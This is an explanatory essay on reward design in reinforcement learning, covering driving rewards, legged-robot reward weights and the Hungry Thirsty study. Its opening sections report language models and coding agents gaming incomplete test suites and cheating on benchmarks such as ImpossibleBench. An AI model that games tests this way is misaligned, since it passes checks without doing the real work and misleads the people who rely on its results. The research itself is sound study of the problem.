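Pan and colleagues expected hacking to get worse as agents improved, and the closest recent test supports them. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. They counted a program as a hack if it did well on those tests but failed almost all of the complete set. With the same training, the hack rate reached 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 86%. Similarly, in *Countdown-Code* (2026), true reward stalled or dropped in several models as cheating began.

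The link between capability and cheating is less consistent when comparing finished models. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses programming tasks that models can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and the strongest one tested, GPT-5, cheated 54% of the time on one set of tasks. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. Coding agents built software from a specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature. Hidden tests then used the features together. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests, and the stronger models lost fewer points on the hidden ones, though all lost some. The largest gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, and letting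 the agents work longer did not reliably close them. But this measure does not distinguish a program written in good faith whose parts fail to work together from one that memorises the tests, so some of the stronger models' advantage may be better programming.

Training affects how often models hack rewards, as does capability. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited flaws more often, while several production models with broader training hardly ever did. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version from the same family with extra reinforcement learning. The survey draws no general conclusion about model size from such rates, because the models also differ in training, prompting and design.

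*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the mixed results. It studied two small language models that could earn reward by solving problems or by hacking. When the researchers made the problems easier, one model kept solving them honestly and never went back to hacking, but the other, which still solved fewer, did. Hacking came sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions counted in each update. Greater capability can therefore increase or reduce hacking, because a better model is better both at finding flaws and at earning the reward honestly.

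If so, shaping is vulnerable to hacking because designers add bonuses where honest success is rare. The agent then gets little reward from doing the task to compete with a bonus it can collect without doing it. The direct evidence on dense rewards is poor. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, report less hacking with dense rewards than with sparse ones, but they rely heavily on their own automatic detectors to identify hacking.

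### Harmless shaping with the wrong goal

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) combines a faulty task specification with potential-based shaping to study a flawed goal separately from flawed guidance. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one with a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The true reward is 1 for each unit delivered to the bin. The proxy is the number of cells that a cheap sensor reads as clean, which includes dirty cells covered by a rug. This number starts at 20 and can reach 24.

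During training, the agent earned the change in the sensor reading plus a shaping reward based on its distance from the nearest dirt or, when carrying dirt, from the bin. Osei chose the potential-based form to speed up learning without adding a new incentive to cheat. After 500 episodes of 40 steps, the agent covered two dirty cells and delivered no dirt, finishing with a sensor reading of 23 out of 24 and a true reward of 0 out of 4.

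The fault here is in the original reward, not the shaping. Policy-invariant shaping preserves the best policies of whatever reward the designer starts with, so if that reward favors hiding dirt, good shaping helps the agent learn to hide it.

Osei then trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for covering dirt or for still holding some at the end. It also reached a reading of 23, used no rugs and delivered two units. The robot can raise the reading in only three ways, by delivering a unit, covering it, or picking it up and never delivering it, so the penalty covers exactly the ways that don't involve a delivery. The rise in the reading therefore equals the true reward plus the number of penalised events. The second agent's reading rose by 3 and its true reward was 2, so it ended an episode still holding one unit, although Osei says its policy never does this. The first agent's figures do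 not quite add up, since a rise from 20 to 23 needs three cells and the published tally has two.

Both results come from a single layout, and the second can't be attributed to the penalty alone. The agent with the penalty also trained for 300 more episodes and had demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations during training, and the agent's true reward fell towards that of the agent without a penalty.

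## Why is a dense reward hard to write by hand?

A walking robot should follow commands, save energy and avoid wearing out its joints. A car should arrive on time without hitting anything or making its passengers sick. Designers usually turn such a list into one number per time step by measuring each item, multiplying it by a weight and adding up the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The terms come in different units, so their weights set how much of one offsets a given amount of another. If a metre of progress adds 1 and a crash subtracts 10, crashing increases the total reward whenever it gets the car more than ten metres further. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most of the driving papers it covered simply added their terms together. Others tuned the weights by hand, although there are no clear guidelines for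 balancing safety against progress or comfort.

### Eight terms for a walking robot

*Bridging the Gap* (2026) trains legged robots to move at a commanded speed. For three four-legged models from the manufacturer Unitree, the reward has eight terms:

| Term | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded horizontal velocity | 1.5 | The task |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | 0.75 | The task |
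| Vertical velocity of the body, squared | −2.0 | Less bouncing |
| Roll and pitch rates, squared | −0.05 | Less rocking |
| Joint torques, squared | −0.0002 | Less energy and strain |
| Joint accelerations | −0.00000025 | Smoother movement |
| Change in action since the last step | −0.01 | Fewer abrupt commands |
| Time the feet spend in the air | 0.01 | Proper steps |

*Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), which builds its reward the same way, calls the first two terms the task and the rest style. Some style terms measure things an owner would care about, such as energy use, but the air-time term is a heuristic. According to *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025), it encourages a robot to take distinct steps instead of shuffling. *Affordance-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Pedipulation* (2026) applies the term only when the commanded speed is above a threshold, presumably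 because a robot told to stand still could otherwise earn reward by marching on the spot.

The weights alone do not show how much each term matters. The reward for matching the horizontal velocity is

1.5 × exp(−error² / 0.25)

so a perfect match earns 1.5 per step, and an error of 0.1 metres per second costs about 0.06. Bouncing at 0.17 metres per second costs the same. The weight on joint acceleration is eight million times smaller than the weight on bouncing, but joints can accelerate very fast. If the penalty uses squares, as the torque penalty does, and each of the robot's twelve joints accelerates at 200 radians per second squared, the cost is 0.12. That is six times the cost of bouncing at 0.1 metres per second.

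Walking takes torque, accelerates the joints and shakes the body, so most of the style terms penalise it. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 0.2 metres per second still earns 1.28 out of 1.5. If walking would add more than 0.22 in penalties, standing still earns more. At a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second that threshold rises to 0.95, so the same weights could produce a robot that walks only when the commanded speed is high enough.

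The style terms also conflict, since longer steps earn more reward for air time but may need more torque and cause more bouncing. The penalty for vertical velocity makes sense only on flat ground. A robot climbing a 30-degree staircase at a horizontal speed of 0.5 metres per second loses 0.17 reward per time step just for going up.

Designers can seldom reuse reward weights from another robot. *Around the World* (2026) penalises squared torques too, but its robot weighs 270 grams and has tiny motors, so the penalty's weight is −10, which is 50,000 times larger. *Efficient Learning of A Unified Policy For Whole-body Manipulation and Locomotion Skills* (2025) notes that such penalties need separate tuning for each robot that combines legs with an arm. Weights may also need retuning when the learning algorithm changes. *FastTD3* (2025) used its own algorithm to train a humanoid with a reward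 that others had tuned for PPO, a widely used algorithm. The robot moved its arms so abruptly that its gait was unusable on real hardware.

Eight terms is a modest number. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) uses 14 terms for one robot and 16 for another. The weights in *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) range from −120 to −0.00001. Its style penalties start at zero and rise over the first 10,000 training steps so that the robot learns faster. But long lists may not always be necessary. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) kept only the terms considered essential and still trained a humanoid to walk on rough ground and withstand pushes.

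### Nineteen papers on driving

The most thorough study of hand-written rewards is the one by Knox and colleagues. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten in detail and wrote to the researchers for missing information. They then applied eight checks:

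| Check | Warning sign | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, 2 arguably |
| Preference order | The reward ranks a worse trip above a better one | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
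| Learnable loopholes | Agents learn bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant cases, one subtle one |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome people care about | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the agent behaves well | 8 of the 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out details such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

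A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while the last four only give reason to suspect a fault. For example, tuning a reward by trial and error may remove obvious loopholes, but it can also fit the reward to one algorithm and one training length, as seems to have happened with the humanoid's arms.

Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping reward from the task reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe, and only two acknowledged using it.

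Several of the rewards penalised distance from the lane centre. In a racing game, Jaritz and colleagues set the reward to the car's speed multiplied by a factor that fell as the car moved away from the middle of the track. Racing drivers go faster by using the full width of the track in a bend. Jaritz and colleagues acknowledged that their car did not find the best line, partly because it always tried to stay in the middle.

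Other papers penalised changing lanes. Knox and colleagues point out that this discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian or a driver who is behaving unpredictably. Min and colleagues subtracted 0.25 from the reward for each lane change and added 0.5 for overtaking. To pass a slow car and return to its lane, the agent has to change lanes twice, so the penalties cancel the bonus. One paper penalised steering away from straight ahead, which lowers the car's reward in every bend, and another penalised having the turn signal on.

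### Two goals, or a goal and a hint

Rewards that contain only real goals also involve conflicts. A penalty for fuel use discourages a car from accelerating, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that this does no harm if the weights are right, because the penalty for a collision is far larger than the penalty for the fuel. The agent may then do slightly worse on one real goal, but only to gain something worth more on another. But when it gives up part of a real goal to satisfy a heuristic, the total reward rises while the result gets worse.

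Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the designer can add the terms without inventing weights. Unlike the lane centre, small risks of death have a price. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. A manoeuvre that saves $1 of fuel but adds a one-in-a-million risk of death would therefore cost $11.60 in risk and not be worth making. If the added risk were one in a hundred million, it would cost 12 cents, and the manoeuvre would be worth making.

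The same reasoning applies to comfort. Abouelazm and colleagues found two papers that penalised hard braking, a penalty that can conflict with safety. Passengers dislike hard braking, so the penalty belongs in the reward, but it has to be small enough that the car still brakes hard for a child in the road.

Real goals can be hard to measure. Knox and colleagues considered measuring a taxi's progress by the share of the route it completed. A taxi that always stops halfway would then score 50% on average, the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though the researchers would much rather use the second.

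### Faster learning, lower ceiling

Suppose an agent with a shaping reward reaches 70% of the best possible performance in a day and then stops improving. Without shaping, it would reach 10% in a day and 90% in two weeks. A designer who compares the two after a day will keep the shaping reward. When progress stops, the designer has no reason to blame the reward, because nobody knows what the best possible performance is. The shaped return R′ may even be close to its maximum.

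In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends writing the task reward first, adding any shaping separately, and plotting both returns. If the shaped return keeps rising while the task return falls, the shaping is at fault.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) shows how a comparison of rewards can depend on when and how it is made. The researchers used CARLA, a driving simulator, and started with the reward from an earlier agent, Roach. This reward compares the car's speed, position and heading at each step with those chosen by a hand-written planner. Their own reward is based on the percentage of the route completed. Minor violations such as speeding reduce it by a factor, and a major one such as a collision ends the episode.

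They trained agents with both rewards and varied the batch size, the amount of experience that the algorithm averages over for each update. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction:

| Reward | Score at batch size 256 | Score at batch size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, with detailed guidance | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

At the usual batch size of 256, agents trained on the detailed reward scored 13 points higher than those trained on the simpler one, and a designer could reasonably have stopped testing there. With a much larger batch, agents trained on the detailed reward stayed still on many routes, because a stationary car keeps its good position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues then trained agents on the simpler reward for 300 million steps with the larger batch, and the score reached 64.

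The score of 2 reflects stalled learning and does not show that the reward had a lower ceiling. Nor did anyone train an agent on the detailed reward for 300 million steps. But the detailed reward treats the planner's decisions as correct even when they are poor, and more training may not fix that flaw. Jaeger and colleagues also found a loophole. At a red light the planner's desired speed is zero, so a waiting car earns the full speed reward. Lights in CARLA stay red much longer than they stay green, and some agents learned to sit through the green light and collect more reward at the next red. Many later stopped doing this but still slowed down when approaching a green light.

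### Crashing or staying parked

To check a reward's preferences, Knox and colleagues compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Anyone would prefer the second, but seven of the nine rewards for which they could do the calculation gave the crash a higher return. (The tenth came from a task in which collisions seemed to be impossible.)

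Min and colleagues' reward, one of the seven, gives 1 per time step at 80 kilometres per hour and subtracts 10 for a collision. Knox and colleagues had to assume 30 steps per second, and at that rate the car makes up for the collision penalty in a third of a second. Halfway through a one-kilometre drive, it has accumulated a reward of 675, while a parked car gets nothing. Another reward gives 1 per metre and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so wrecking the car lowers the reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. A weight that small suggests that someone had a different unit of damage in mind.

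All seven reward functions that failed included shaping, and the two that passed did not. But shaping may not be the main reason for the failures. Most of the seven rewarded speed or distance, which is close to a real goal, and penalized crashes too lightly.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns this check into a score. A person looks at many pairs of trips and says which trip in each pair is better. The score measures how well the reward's ranking agrees with the person's, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

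*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the score helps people tune weights. Eleven practitioners, all with advanced degrees, set the eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. They watched 15 pairs of video clips and learned which clip in each pair an expert preferred. After every change to the weights, they saw the return each clip would now receive. Six of them also saw the score.

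Participants changed the weights about 50 times without the score and 44 times with it. Agents trained on the finished rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts if the designer had not seen the score and in 63% if the designer had. The standard error for the first group was also 20 percentage points. If it was calculated across the group's five participants, one of them must have written a reward that worked nearly every time, and the other four must have failed almost completely. The groups are too small to show precisely how much seeing the score helped, but the task was clearly hard even though participants did not have to invent the terms themselves. Methods such as the one in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adjust the weights automatically during training.

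### One crash every 110 metres

A reward can rank outcomes correctly and still encourage too much risk. In an example from Knox's lecture, a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten then earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 per trip, which is more than the 0 for staying parked.

Knox and colleagues measure this tolerance with an *indifference point*, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same. One of the two rewards that passed the parked-car check came from Isele and colleagues, who trained a car to cross a junction. It charges 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and pays 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that the crossing is 20 metres long and takes four seconds:

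| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| The car arrives after 4 seconds | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| The car waits until the 20-second limit | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |
| The car crashes halfway, after 2 seconds | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

If the car succeeds with probability *p*, driving and waiting are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives *p* = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving as long as the car crashes less than about once in six attempts. At that rate it completes 5.06 crossings for every crash, plus the half crossing that ends in the crash. That makes 5.56 crossings of 20 metres, or about 110 metres of driving per crash.

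The figure depends on details that a designer might not connect with safety. When something blocked the car's view of the junction, Isele and colleagues raised the time limit to 60 seconds. The total penalty for waiting until the limit then rises from 1 to 3. If a successful crossing still took four seconds, crossing would score better than waiting even with a crash in about one attempt in three, although a driver with a blocked view should be more careful.

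For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States. That age group drives the fewest kilometres per crash, roughly 75,000 when sober. The researchers assumed that alcohol raises the risk 37 times, which gives roughly one crash every 2,000 kilometres. All nine rewards allow more frequent crashes than that. The strictest, from a system called LeTS-Drive, subtracts more than 2,000 for a crash at walking pace but still allows one crash per kilometre, 2,000 times the drunk teenagers' rate.

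The junction reward allows more than 18,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the drunk teenagers have. The comparison is rough, since a junction is more dangerous than an average stretch of road and a simulated crash hurts nobody, but the danger of junctions can hardly explain such a large gap.

To match even the drunk teenagers, Isele and colleagues would have had to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000. An agent that is still learning would then have a strong incentive to stay put. *DriveMind* (2025) describes milder versions of this problem. A reward dominated by safety penalties produced overcautious driving, and agents that earned nothing for progress hardly moved. Knox mentions that large penalties can also cause trouble in software that clips rewards to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 180,000 ends up the same size as the reward for arriving.

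### Driving rewards since the survey

Abouelazm and colleagues (2024) found only Knox and colleagues' checks for validating driving rewards, and they considered some of these impractical to do by hand. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists poorly shaped rewards among the field's main weaknesses and notes that researchers usually test only a few hand-written versions. Some newer systems learn part of the reward from data, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also describes several that use hand-designed, weighted terms.

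The newer route-completion reward of Jaeger and colleagues also fails the parked-car check, because it ranks some unsafe policies above staying parked. It gives up to 100 for completing the route and subtracts 1 for a collision, so a car that drives perfectly and crashes halfway gets 49, while a parked car gets 0. The best policy is still to finish the route without a collision. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small on purpose, so that an agent early in training would not lose reward by starting to drive.

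*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, but still includes a small reward for keeping aligned with the lane. Its collision penalty is a random number between 0 and 3, plus a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second, so the penalty at 10 metres per second is between 1 and 4. Counting only the goal and the collision, driving at that speed has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in five with the highest penalty, or one in two with the lowest. The designers draw many of the weights at random to avoid fixing a single trade-off between the reward terms during training. Jaeger and colleagues point out that someone still had to tune the weights of GIGAFLOW, an earlier system of this kind, after training to get a good driver.

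## What mistakes do people make when they design rewards?

Booth and colleagues studied how people design rewards, whereas the driving survey could examine only finished ones. They watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience talk aloud as they designed a reward for a small simulated world. Sixteen submitted rewards that favored the wrong policy in at least one version of the task. Most participants scored each situation by how good it seemed, and few mentioned that the agent would add the scores up.

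### Food in one corner, water in another

Hungry Thirsty is a square grid world with some inner walls, food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and eating keeps hunger away for one step. It can drink only at the water, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of getting thirsty again at each step. Its task is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, so a good agent eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back.

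Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the task reward and the rewards of two participants, P25 and P23:

| State | Task reward | P25 | P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings. They had an hour and had to train at least three agents before submitting their best combination. During training, they could see both of the curves that Knox recommends plotting, the number of steps without hunger and the return under their own reward. They could also see a map of where the agent spent its time.

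All but one of the participants (97%) shaped the reward, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the task reward alone. Booth and colleagues conclude that experts tend to shape rewards even when they don't need to. But the participants also had a reason to do so, because the designers of the ten best agents earned a $10 bonus, and the ranking used cumulative performance, which favours agents that learn quickly.

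To check a submitted reward, Booth and colleagues calculated its best policy directly, using a method called value iteration, and compared that policy with the best one under the task reward. A reward could not fail this check just because an agent had stalled while learning. They did this for the easiest and the hardest placement of the food and water:

| Grid | Participants | Reward valid in the easiest layout | Reward valid in the hardest layout |
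|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

The remaining 53% (16 participants) failed, in the paper's terms, to encode the task. At least 11 of them designed a reward that worked in the easiest layout but not when the food and water were far apart.

Participants could easily miss this by trial and error. Each new agent got a random layout, and in eight of the twelve possible layouts the food and water are in neighbouring corners. A participant who trained only three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing them in opposite corners.

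### Drinking for ever

P25 explained the reward in the table by ranking the states. Being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, so it got 1, and being both was worst, so it got −1. P25 thought being only hungry was better than being only thirsty. This ranking is defensible, because an agent that is not thirsty can go and eat. But the best policy under P25's reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

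A simplified count shows why. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance in the 4 × 4 grid, and the agent has just had a drink:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat until thirsty | about 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × −1 = −9 |
| Total | 28 | 3.7 |

The trip to the food earns an average reward of about 0.13 per step, while drinking earns 0.3. This estimate ignores discounting, and it overstates the trip's value because the agent has a 61% chance of getting thirsty before it reaches the food. If the food is three steps away, the same calculation gives 7.9 over 16 steps, or 0.49 per step, so the trip is worthwhile.

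P25's mistake was small. If the best state earns 1 and the worst earns −1, the nine-step trip is no longer worthwhile once "hungry, not thirsty" earns more than about 0.05. P23's reward is even closer to the threshold. By the same count, the trip earns 0.502 per step and staying at the water earns 0.5. The count ignores the risk of thirst on the way, which is enough to make staying the better choice. Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under P23's reward does stay at the water when the food and water are farthest apart.

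Participant P23 recognized that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", because the agent would rather collect it at the water than look for food. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate, whereas 83% ranked the states by how good they were.

Booth and colleagues consider this neglect of accumulation the main cause of the invalid rewards, based on a close reading of what participants said. The counts alone would not establish it. 25 people ranked the states and only 16 submitted an invalid reward, so at least nine people ranked the states and still submitted a valid one. P23 did think about accumulation but submitted an invalid reward.

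P25's ranking would have worked better as a value function than as a reward. A state can have a high value just because it is a good place to start from, but if the designer rewards the agent for being in that state, the agent may never leave.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Participants tried four different rewards on average. Half of them named a specific fault at least once before changing their reward, but others guessed. P28, for example, gave one state "some arbitrary small value". In a survey of 24 practitioners that accompanies the study, 22 had also used trial and error for their most recent reward, much like the designers of the driving rewards.

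A designer who tests every reward with the same algorithm may choose one that suits only that algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*. They define a reward as overfit if it gives better task performance than some alternative in the conditions where the designer tested it, but worse performance than that alternative across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments.

To test how much the conditions matter, they built 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty by setting each of the four numbers to one of nine values between −1 and 1, leaving out combinations that plainly favour staying at the water. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent not hungry during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. To compare algorithms, they used 107 rewards that participants had written, all valid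 in the easiest layout.

| What changed | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, six pairings of four algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

The correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of rewards and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.07 means the rankings agree on about 54% of pairs, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

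Some rewards ranked very differently when the discount factor or the algorithm changed. Q-learning agents trained with [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], listed in the same order as in the table of states, spent about 6 of the 200 steps not hungry at γ = 0.99 and 47 at γ = 0.8, averaged across a thousand further runs. With [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], the algorithm DDQN averaged 46 steps and A2C almost none. When Booth and colleagues repeated the DDQN and A2C comparison with 30 new runs, the gap shrank to about 28 against 3, as one would expect after picking out an extreme case, but it was still large.

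Chance probably accounts for part of the disorder, since ten runs per reward give only a rough ranking. In a thousand more runs at γ = 0.8, reported in the paper's appendix, the reward that had originally come first at that setting averaged 44 steps without hunger, while the one that had come first at γ = 0.99 averaged 54. The original ranking at γ = 0.8 therefore had the wrong reward in first place. At γ = 0.5 the two winners were about equal.

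The reward that did well at all three discount factors, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], does not depend on thirst. It is the task reward multiplied by 0.55, with 0.05 subtracted at every step, and because every episode lasts 200 steps, neither change affects which policy is best. The small penalty may help Q-learning explore, since actions that achieve nothing end up with estimates below zero, which makes untried actions look better. At the higher learning rate, though, this reward averaged 27 steps, against 38 for a reward that had come first there. For A2C and PPO, the best of the 107 rewards was the task reward itself. So in this world a designer could have done very well without rewarding drinking.

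### Did the participants overfit?

Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as overfitting if a discarded reward beat the submitted one by a clear margin with at least one of the three algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) overfitted.

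The measure counts overfitting readily, because a discarded reward has to beat the chosen one by only four steps without hunger per episode and has three chances to do so. The test also leaves out the algorithm and settings the participant had used, so it can show that someone discarded a better reward, but not that they did so because the worse one suited their own algorithm. A stricter version in the appendix averages performance over the three algorithms, and by that measure 11 of 24 participants (46%) overfitted.

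With DDQN, the reward that participant P20 discarded, [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], led to about 28 steps without hunger per episode, while the one P20 submitted, [−5, 15, 5, 100], led to 0.2. Divided by 100, the submitted reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is nearly the same as the discarded one. Multiplying a reward by 100 does not change the best policy, but it makes the values a neural network has to predict 100 times larger, which can destabilize training. P20 had probably used the scaling factor that other participants also commented on, such as P25, who had "heard that reward scaling is pretty important".

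Overfitting also makes it hard to compare algorithms. Suppose a team adds a component to its algorithm, tunes the reward until the agent performs well, and then removes the component to see whether it was useful. If performance drops, that may only be because the team tuned the reward with the component in place. Similarly, in the driving experiments with two batch sizes, the better reward depended on the batch size. Practitioners also reuse rewards from other projects, and 15 of the 24 surveyed had started from one that somebody else had written, possibly for a different algorithm.

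Booth and colleagues recommend defining two versions of the reward. One defines the task and stays fixed, so that everyone can measure success the same way. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm, like the learning rate, that designers can tune freely.

### One small grid

The participants came from four American universities, and all but one were students: 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven undergraduates. Anyone who had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth counted as an expert. A professional with a month would check a reward more thoroughly than a student with an hour. But the task was also much easier than real reward design, because someone had already defined success, the reward had only four numbers, and an agent took minutes to train.

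Hungry Thirsty may also make this mistake more likely, because drinking is necessary and the agent can repeat it endlessly. The 53% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of faulty rewards in practice. The study does show that people who know how reinforcement learning works can make mistakes when designing a reward with only four numbers, even when the task score is on the screen.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study. Muslimani and colleagues modified the Hungry Thirsty task and asked 11 practitioners to choose between ready-made rewards to match an expert's preferences. This tests whether people can recognise a good reward, which is easier than writing one. The Lunar Lander experiment, in which practitioners did badly at tuning weights without an alignment score, is closer to an independent check, but it was very small.

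*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes a more orderly process, in which the designer first lists the outcomes that matter. The method then picks reward terms that cover those outcomes without counting any of them twice. Next, the designer chooses which of two results they prefer, and the method uses these preferences to narrow the range of possible weights. Since the terms describe outcomes, the designer never has to decide how much an intermediate state such as "hungry, not thirsty" is worth.

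### Rewarding an agent by hand

People make a similar mistake when they reward an agent live. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied trainers who watched an agent and pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it. The agent learned to predict this feedback and used its predictions as the reward.

People who train agents tend to give more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone looked back at 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a car up a hill. Of these, 45 had given more reward than punishment, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game had given more reward than punishment overall.

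If reaching the goal ends the episode, this generosity lets an agent collect more reward by staying away than by arriving, as it did for the drone that hovered above its landing pad. Knox and Stone trained new agents on the recorded feedback of the 19 hill-driving trainers, using different discount factors. Agents with low discount factors did best. At γ = 0.99, the feedback of 18 trainers led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 1 the feedback of all 19 did. The agents that failed collected more predicted reward than those that reached the top.

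Those trainers had originally taught agents with γ = 0, which consider only the next reward, and they might have behaved differently with an agent that also considered later rewards. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which 42 people recruited online guided a simulated robot through a maze of 30 cells. Each person's robot used one of five discount factors (γ) throughout. Success again fell as γ rose. The trainers adapted, and at γ = 0.99 and above most gave more punishment than reward. But after training, the feedback from 35 of the 42 still added up to a positive total around at least one loop in the maze, so a robot with γ = 1 would have earned the most reward by circling forever.

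A short-sighted agent avoids the trap. With γ = 0, it picks the action it expects to earn the most immediate reward from the trainer, so the rewards around a loop never add up. This suits trainers who judge each move on its merits, and it explains why earlier systems that learned from human reward used unusually low discount factors. But the trainer has to teach every move, because the agent learns what to do in each place without learning the goal.

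Knox and Stone also avoided this problem by sending the robot back to the start whenever it reached the goal, so that arriving no longer ended its rewards. Robots with γ = 0.99 then learned about as well as short-sighted ones, and they seemed to learn something about the goal itself. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots at γ = 0.99 found another one, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values.

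With this remedy, the agent no longer loses reward by reaching the goal, but repeating a loop is still the best policy if it gives more reward per step than the task does. Hungry Thirsty also has no goal that ends the episode, yet P25's agent still stays at the water.

### Treats as messages

People may reward good steps to tell the learner that those steps were right. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe an owner who gives a dog, Fido, a biscuit for every step along the path to the house. Fido learns the route if he takes a biscuit to mean "that was right", but if he only wants biscuits, he walks back and forth along the path to collect more and never goes into the house.

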